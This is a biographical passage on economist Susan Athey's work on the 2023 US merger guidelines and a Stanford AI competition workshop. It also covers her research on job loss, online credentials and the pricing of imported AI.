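The largest project of Athey's term was a new set of merger guidelines. The Division shares merger control with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the two agencies publish guidelines to explain how they decide which mergers to challenge. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges often consult them. The 2023 edition replaced the 2010 guidelines on mergers between competitors and the 2020 guidelines on mergers between firms at different stages of production. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) called it a major departure from both.

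Athey was one of many contributors to the 2023 Merger Guidelines. The Justice Department and the FTC had begun the revision in January 2022, before she arrived, and they published a draft in July 2023 and the final text that December. She and Aviv Nevo, who led the FTC's economists, explained the changes in an article in which they thanked ten colleagues by name for their work on the drafting. In a panel discussion published in Antitrust Magazine, *Conversation About 2023 DOJ/FTC Merger Guidelines* (2024), the Division's policy director, David Lawrence, credited the expanded material on platforms largely to her expertise.

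In Palo Alto she had said that the guidelines should make the economics clear, so that expert witnesses would not waste pages debating what the guidelines meant. Courts could then focus on the facts of each merger.

Athey considered the agencies' treatment of uncertainty the most significant change. The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The 2010 guidelines had also stressed "may be", but the new guidelines base the analysis on assessing risk. This matters most for long-term harm. If a merger makes it harder for new firms to enter a market, nobody can say which firms would have entered or what they would have charged. Athey thought many plausible scenarios could together show a reasonable probability of harm, even if nobody could put a figure on each one.

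She also thought this was closer to how researchers treat evidence, because an expert would not have to claim more precision than a model could give. She cited the Division's successful challenge to JetBlue's purchase of Spirit, a low-cost airline, as an example of a court taking risk seriously. JetBlue planned to convert Spirit's planes and use its own pricing, and the judge focused on the risk to passengers who depended on cheap fares.

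Martha Samuelson, head of the consulting firm Analysis Group, objected on the panel that the agencies had tilted the new guidelines against mergers. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies compared what would probably happen with and without the merger. Under the new ones, she thought, they worried more about allowing a harmful merger than about blocking a beneficial one. Lawrence replied that Congress had made that choice when it wrote "may be", and that a reasonable probability could be less than 51%. He thus largely conceded her description of the standard, but they still disagreed about whether the law requires it.

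### The concentration test

The guidelines also contain a numerical test based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If five firms have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest merge, their combined share is 25, so 625 replaces 225 + 100 and the index rises by 300, to 2,550.

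The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. This merger does both, so the companies would have to rebut the presumption. The further a merger exceeds the thresholds, the stronger the companies' evidence has to be.

The thresholds in the 2010 guidelines were 200 and 2,500, and this merger would have exceeded those too. The change affects smaller deals. Suppose six firms have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15, 5 and 5 percent, and the firm with 15 percent buys one of the smallest. The index rises by 150, from 2,200 to 2,350, which exceeds both new thresholds but neither old one.

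The new thresholds restored those in force from 1982 to 2010. The agencies had raised them in 2010 because they rarely challenged mergers below the higher levels. Athey compared this to raising a speed limit from 65 to 75 because the police ticket only drivers who exceed 75. The police will then start to ticket only those above 80. She supported the lower thresholds by arguing that firms may charge more when they have fewer rivals, even if each acts alone, and that a small group can more easily avoid competing hard without an explicit agreement.

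Bruce Hoffman, a merger lawyer who once ran the FTC's competition bureau, told the panel that no data supported the change. Lawrence cited studies of past mergers. In one, Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman found that 50 mergers in packaged consumer goods had raised prices by 1.5% on average and cut quantities sold by 2.3%. An average like this suggests that some harmful mergers got through, but it does not show where the threshold should be. Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston addressed that question and concluded that the 2010 thresholds were probably too lax. Athey said that the change was among the least controversial in the public comments, and that many centrist economists had asked for it.

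### Platforms and dominant firms

The 2023 merger guidelines were the first to discuss platforms at length. They cover competition between platforms, competition among the businesses on a platform, and attempts to displace a platform. Much of the text sets out the reasoning that Athey wanted to settle before a case reached court.

Suppose the leading food delivery app buys a popular restaurant chain and removes it from a rival app. Some diners then leave the rival, so other restaurants get fewer orders there and leave as well. With a weaker rival, the leading app can charge every remaining restaurant a higher commission. Each step is standard economics but uncertain. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all four happening would be 41%. The deal would be cleared under a "more likely than not" standard, but might not be under Lawrence's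 reading of the law.

Hoffman objected to the guidelines' use of the term "conflict of interest" for a platform that sells its own products alongside other firms'. He argued that selling both usually helps customers and often lowers prices. Athey replied "I completely disagree", and Hoffman told her she was "just wrong". But Athey agreed that a grocery store's own brand need not hurt anyone, and Hoffman agreed that a platform's own products can do harm under certain conditions. They differed over how common those conditions are and whether the term would prejudice readers against an ordinary business practice.

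A related guideline covers mergers that entrench a dominant firm. Athey was especially concerned about periods of technological change, such as the move to mobile phones, when customers are switching products anyway and a newcomer has a rare chance to win them. A dominant firm that buys the newcomer removes the threat and its own reason to innovate. Samuelson countered that such turning points are much easier to recognise afterwards, and feared that the rule would in effect stop successful firms from buying anyone.

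The draft had applied this guideline to firms with a market share of 30%. After criticism, the agencies replaced that figure with evidence of lasting market power, which is a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing its business. Athey said she had worked hard to distinguish mergers that exclude rivals from those that make a firm more efficient. She said the economist Fiona Scott Morton, who had criticized the draft, was satisfied with the final version. Scott Morton had written a paper with Athey in 2021, so her support is not fully independent.

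### Workers and services without a price

Mergers can also reduce competition among buyers, including employers. Two hospitals may treat different patients but hire from the same pool of nurses. If they merge, nurses have one fewer employer to choose from, and their pay may suffer even if no patient pays more. In Chicago, Athey added that lower demand for nurses means fewer people go to nursing school, which leaves a shortage later.

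The 2010 guidelines had already said that their principles applied to buyers. Athey told the panel that an economist can swap buyer and seller in the equations, but she had found that this confused other people. The new text therefore explains the reasoning for labour markets and includes working conditions as well as wages.

The agencies made a similar change to the test they use to define a market. They imagine a single firm controlling all the products in a proposed market and ask whether it could profitably impose a small but significant price increase. If too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow. The test now also covers any other worsening of terms, so it can be applied to free services. Samuelson's example was a social network that shows its users more advertisements. Hoffman said that specialists had always read the test this way, but Lawrence had faced lawyers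 who told courts that only price counted.

### The economists' objections and what happened next

Cornerstone Research's *A Summary of Comments on the 2023 Draft Merger Guidelines* (2024) found that the new presentation was controversial even among supporters of stronger enforcement. The draft stated what mergers "should not" do, cited many court cases and put the economic tools in appendices. Some economists took this as a sign that economics had become less important. Athey and Nevo replied that the agencies had never intended that, and had grouped the tools together because they applied to every kind of merger. The final version moved the tools into the main text, stated that companies could rebut every guideline, and described how mergers "can violate the law".

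Even after these revisions, *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and The Role of Economics* described the final text as a radical change in the agencies' philosophy. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines: A Critical Assessment* warned that if every administration wrote its own guidelines, they would lose their standing as a durable guide to economic thinking. Sixteen other former chief economists of the two agencies, who had served under both parties, shared its author's concern.

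The next administration kept the guidelines. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, announced that they remained in effect, and said that "constant turnover undermines agency credibility". He noted in a memo to staff that earlier presidents had also kept guidelines they inherited. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, made the same decision, and both men called the text "not perfect", according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). They kept the guidelines for reasons of stability and cost, so their decision did not settle the argument about the economics.

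Enforcement did become more flexible. Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, reported that both agencies were open to letting companies sell parts of a business so that a merger could go ahead. The agencies can settle more cases this way without changing the guidelines. Gail Slater, the Division's head, left in February 2026, and Assefi, her interim replacement, continued the policy.

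### The Stanford meeting on AI

Athey's last major public event in the post was a one-day workshop on competition in AI, held at Stanford on 30 May 2024. The Division organised it with Stanford's business school and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Athey oversaw the programme, according to SIEPR's *All eyes on AI* (2024). She also interviewed two computer scientists on stage, as the agenda in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. Her interview with Percy Liang was about the large models that underlie many AI products, and the one with Andrew Ng was about the applications that companies build with them.

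Kanter said in his opening speech that AI depends on huge amounts of data and computing power, which could favour firms that are already dominant. Without competition, he said, AI companies could also underpay the writers and artists whose work they use. He set out the Division's position that there was no exemption for AI, and said it was examining the industry under existing law.

Athey spoke more about trade-offs, telling SIEPR that policymakers could do harm by acting too fast or too slowly. She said economists could help them weigh safety concerns about AI against the benefits to competition from open models, which other developers can use and adapt. SIEPR reported that the participants agreed open-source AI was critical to competition. The speakers included a representative of a venture capital firm and the general counsel of Mistral, a French developer of open models, who had a commercial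 interest in that conclusion.

Athey was still chief economist at the time of the workshop, but she had recently stepped down when she joined the panel on the merger guidelines on 23 July 2024.

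## Her research and views on AI, workers and market power

In recent years Athey has studied what happens to people who lose their jobs, and how much of the gain from AI will go to the companies that sell it. There is much better data on job loss, because workplaces were closing long before people attributed closures to AI.

### Who loses most when a workplace closes

In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2026), Athey, Simon and colleagues followed about 180,000 Swedish workers who lost their jobs when about 21,000 workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. They matched each with three similar workers whose workplaces had stayed open, and treated the difference in later earnings as the causal effect of losing the job. On average, those who lost their jobs earned 24% less after one year and still 8% less after ten.

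They then used a causal forest to predict each worker's loss, using data that excluded that worker's own closure, and ranked the workers by predicted loss. In the first year, the tenth with the largest predicted losses earned 46% less, while the tenth with the smallest earned 5.9% less. Over seven years, the first group lost about two years' pay and the second lost about four months' pay.

Athey gave slightly different figures on a Stanford podcast (McDowell, 2025). She spoke of about 22,000 layoffs, and said that the worst-hit 10 or 20% of workers lost 40 to 45% of their earnings in the first year and still earned about 15% less ten years later. The first-year figure fits the paper, but its results for the ranked groups cover only seven years, so they do not confirm the ten-year figure.

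The hardest-hit workers tended to be older people with little schooling who did routine work, often in manufacturing and in thinly populated areas with high unemployment. Young graduates lost less than 10% of their earnings, while the oldest workers who had not finished high school lost over 40%. But losses also varied widely among workers of similar age and schooling. The worst-affected quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-affected quarter of 55-year-olds who had left school at the minimum age. Even within a single closure, losses ranged from 40% for the most vulnerable tenth of workers to 12% for the least vulnerable tenth.

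The worst-hit tenth had earned less than the typical worker before the closure and had been more likely to lose their jobs. Most of their loss came from not working rather than from taking a lower-paid job, and few moved to another area to find work. Athey and colleagues also found that the best way to target help using only two characteristics was to give priority to older workers in routine occupations.

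Because this was not an experiment, the results depend on how complete the records are. The economists also compared the displaced workers with workers whose workplaces closed a few years later, and the results barely changed. The forest also ranked workers correctly in closures from 2015 and 2016, which it had not been trained on. It is less certain how well the findings apply to AI. In Sweden, educated people in cities recovered quickest, but if AI replaces many of them at once, they may not find new jobs so easily.

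### Two attempts to help

Athey has also tested cheap ways to help people find work or do it better. She worked with Coursera, an online course provider, to study whether employers notice online certificates. *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) reports an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had just finished a technology or business course, most of them in developing countries and without a college degree. A randomly chosen half got a feature that let them post the certificate on their LinkedIn profile in two clicks.

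A year later, Athey and Palikot checked the profiles of about 40,000 participants. The feature had raised the share who posted their certificate by 17 percentage points and the share who reported a new job by 1 percentage point, a 6% increase. If the whole effect came through posting, that is about six extra jobs for every hundred people who posted because of the feature. But sending people to their LinkedIn profile may also have reminded them to add a job they would have found anyway, so the true effect on employment could be smaller.

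Coursera gave the feature to all its users once it saw the results. Athey pointed out on the podcast that a certificate helps less when everybody has one, since it no longer makes anyone stand out. AI creates a similar problem. Emails from students who want to work for her used to arrive every other week or so, and now they arrive every other day. Many of the emails clearly come from ChatGPT, so she deletes most of them. She expects employers to need some new sign that an applicant is serious, and thinks certificates that a computer can verify will keep some value.

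The other project was her lab's tablet application for nurses, which she studied in Cameroon, where trained nurses are scarce. Athey said it had a "huge positive impact" and that the nurses loved it, but she gave no figures. She sees it as a model for how AI could let people with little training do skilled work safely. Such tools are now easy to build, so she worries that many bad ones will appear and wants someone to test them.

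### Jobs, and who will pay for them

Athey thinks the common fear of running out of jobs is poorly defined. Plenty of useful work remains in childcare, elder care, teaching and health care. Most patients, for example, would be healthier if they could talk to a doctor once a month. "The real question is whether the receivers of those services can pay for them," she said in McDowell. If AI makes most people richer, they can buy more care themselves. Otherwise governments, which already fund much of this work, would have to spend more.

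She worries most about places that depend on one kind of job. Her favourite example is call centres, which many former mining and manufacturing towns attracted with low wages after their old employers closed. Call centres already record their calls and connect their workers to the relevant databases, so companies can automate many of these centres quickly and at about the same time. A town's restaurants, hairdressers and property market would then decline too. The Swedish results support this concern, since the worst-hit workers tended to live in areas with few industries and rarely moved away.

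In April 2025 Athey said she was "cautiously optimistic" that the United States could manage the transition to AI. This would require state and national governments to intervene strongly and effectively, and to avoid "unforced errors" such as bad governance, a public turn against redistribution, and trade wars. She was more worried about political anger than about the economics.

By June 2026 she was putting more weight on the speed of change. In *AI at Work*, written for the business school, Petersen (2026) reported that she told a Stanford forum for executives that organisations, regulation and infrastructure all limit how fast AI can replace people, however good the technology is. She also said that 90% of workers in low- and middle-income countries are in firms of ten people or fewer, and that half of those firms consist of one person or one family. A self-employed farmer who uses AI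 to check prices or the weather has no employer to replace him with it. She was still concerned about call centres, but now about the effect of losing them on whole countries. She said that slow change rarely does much damage, but the sudden loss of an export industry can.

### AI as an import

Whether people can afford each other's services depends partly on what AI costs. Athey studied this question with Fiona Scott Morton, the economist who had criticised the draft merger guidelines. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys its AI from a foreign supplier with market power. The supplier charges firms an access fee for the service and a usage fee for each unit of output they make with it.

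The country has two sectors, and neither exports. In one, many firms each sell their own version of a product, and new firms enter until each only covers its costs. A firm in this sector that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers, so its cost per unit becomes the wages of its skilled staff plus the fee for using AI. The displaced workers move to the other sector, which could be care or other personal services. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so unskilled wages fall. When firms decide to adopt AI, they don't take into account this fall in wages or the fact that their fees will leave the country.

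The two fees do different kinds of damage. Firms set their prices at a fixed percentage above cost, so a higher usage fee raises prices. A higher access fee makes it harder for a firm to cover its fixed costs, so fewer can survive. The number of firms is proportional to

αY/(F + φ),

where α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, Y is national income, F is a licence fee that each firm pays at home, and φ is the access fee. If φ is as large as F, the sector supports only half as many firms at the same national income, and consumers have half as many products to choose from.

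Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one formula for how average real income with AI compares with real income without it:

(m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀).

Here m is the cost per unit, σ measures how readily customers switch between products, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with AI. In an invented example, α is 0.5, σ is 5 and AI cuts unit costs by 20%. The first term is then 1.118, a gain of nearly 12%. An access fee equal to the licence fee makes the second term 0.917. If payments abroad and lower wages also reduce national income by 5%, the product is 0.974, which means the country is 2.6% worse off with AI.

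### Double harm

A worker whose wage falls is better off only if prices fall enough to make up for it. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, that a worker spends half her income on the AI-using sector, where prices start at 1, and AI lowers her wage from 1 to 0.9. If other prices stay the same, her real wage is 0.9 divided by the square root of the sector's new price, so she breaks even when that price is 0.81. If it falls to 0.7, her real wage rises to about 1.08. If the supplier's market power holds it at 0.95, her real wage falls to about 0.92.

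Athey and Scott Morton call a worse case "double harm", in which the worker loses when AI arrives at a low price and loses again when that price rises. If cheap AI lowers the sector's price only to 0.85, the worker's real wage falls to 0.98. If the AI supplier then raises its fees and the sector's price climbs to 0.95, the real wage falls to 0.92.

The second loss is surprising, because in standard models a more expensive technology helps the workers it competes with, as firms use less of the technology and hire some workers back. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a firm either automates the work or does not, so a slightly higher fee brings no jobs back and only makes the product more expensive.

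Double harm is most likely when the service sector can easily use unskilled workers in place of skilled ones. Higher fees then lower the real wages of both groups. If the sector needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, higher fees can help unskilled workers, because firms that use AI shrink and release skilled workers, and the service sector then needs more unskilled workers alongside them.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reached a different conclusion about AI prices. They found that an AI company that cared mainly about labour-market stability should at first charge more than its profit-maximising price, especially if its product might displace people on low incomes. A company that cared about overall welfare as well as profit should charge less, close to what the service costs to supply. The two papers are easier to reconcile if one separates jobs that firms have already automated from those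 they have not. A high price can delay automation, but once firms have automated a job, workers pay the high price as consumers and get nothing in return.

### Why capping one fee fails

The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, because a firm can always go back to hiring people. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier. For a given access fee φ, the highest usage fee is

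c × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s,

where c is the cost of making a unit the old way and s is the part of that cost that pays skilled workers, whom the firm needs either way.

Suppose a unit made the old way takes $40 of skilled labour and $60 of unskilled labour, and σ is again 5. With no access fee, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to $60 a unit, all that the firm saves on wages. With an access fee equal to the licence fee, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to $44. A government that bans the access fee therefore lets the usage fee rise from $44 to $60, and prices go up.

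If the government caps only the usage fee, at $30, the supplier can raise the access fee to about 3.2 times the licence fee before firms give up on AI. At the same national income, the number of firms would then fall from half to about a quarter of its level without an access fee. These figures hold wages constant, but they show why Athey and Scott Morton want governments to regulate both fees together.

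The frontier also depends on the displaced workers' wages. If their wage falls by 10%, the unskilled labour in the example costs $54 instead of $60, and with no access fee the supplier can charge at most $54. A policy that raises these workers' wages elsewhere makes them more expensive to rehire, so the supplier can charge more for AI. This is another reason to combine help for workers with controls on the fees.

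### How realistic is the model?

The model assumes that AI profits leave the country, which is roughly true of countries that use AI but have no part in producing it. It fits the United States less well, since several of the largest suppliers are American. Athey and Scott Morton think the model may still be a useful approximation where profits stay in the country but reach few people. If the profits do circulate widely, national income rises and people spend more on services, which supports service-sector wages but also raises service prices.

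The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that every displaced worker finds a job in the other sector, though at a lower wage. In Sweden, the worst-hit workers lost income mostly because they had no job, so the real harm from displacement could be larger than in the model.

The assumption most open to challenge is that the supplier's market power will last. Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, was the paper's discussant at the conference where Athey and Scott Morton presented it, and published a reply in the same volume (Tucker (2025), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"*). Discussing her conference contribution in the Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), she described economists' fear of a "double whammy", in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist takes the gains. She said this fear seemed to rest on the idea that everyone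 would pay for AI through a monthly subscription whose price could rise without limit.

Tucker thought it was too early to know how AI companies would make money. In the late 1990s, she recalled, people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a prominent place in its web browser. That business soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet instead. If advertisers end up paying for AI too, the effects on consumers will be very different from those of a high subscription price.

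This objection matters less for Athey and Scott Morton's model than for a model of consumer AI, because their buyers are firms that use AI in production, and advertising is unlikely to pay for that. Tucker also said that many AI companies were charging by the query, which is a usage fee. Her stronger argument was that experts had predicted two years earlier that new companies would find it very hard to enter the AI market, and had been completely wrong.

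Open models are an important part of that competition. If a firm can run one that does the job well enough, no supplier can charge it much more than the cost of running that model, and the adoption frontier drops far below the wages that the firm saves. Athey and Scott Morton say that open models and fast followers might keep the leading companies' prices down. But they point out that AI depends on several layers of suppliers, including chipmakers and the platforms that distribute applications. A bottleneck in any layer can keep prices high even if the models are cheap.

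### What they want governments to do

Athey and Scott Morton present their proposals partly as questions for further research. They want the price of AI to fall as its costs do, through competition enforcement or regulation of both fees. For displaced workers, they suggest training, more public spending on teaching, nursing and care, and subsidies that make people more productive in those jobs. AI assistants like the one in Cameroon could also help.

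A country that imports AI could also bargain for better terms, for example by controlling access to its data or financial system. Letting its own industries disappear weakens its bargaining position, because rebuilding them takes years and the supplier knows that. Athey and Scott Morton also consider the possibility that a hostile country could gain control of a dominant supplier and use it to do damage rather than make money.

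Open models may also pose security risks. On the podcast, Athey said that how to weigh those risks against the "massive economic benefits of having low prices" was one of the big policy questions she was working on. The paper discusses whether governments should restrict open models on security grounds, but notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown how hard it is to stop other countries from catching up. A restriction might therefore raise prices at home without keeping the technology from anyone.

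Price control could also slow the progress of AI if companies invest in better AI mainly in the hope of monopoly profits and regulators cut those profits too far. Athey and Scott Morton do not estimate how large a cut would have this effect.
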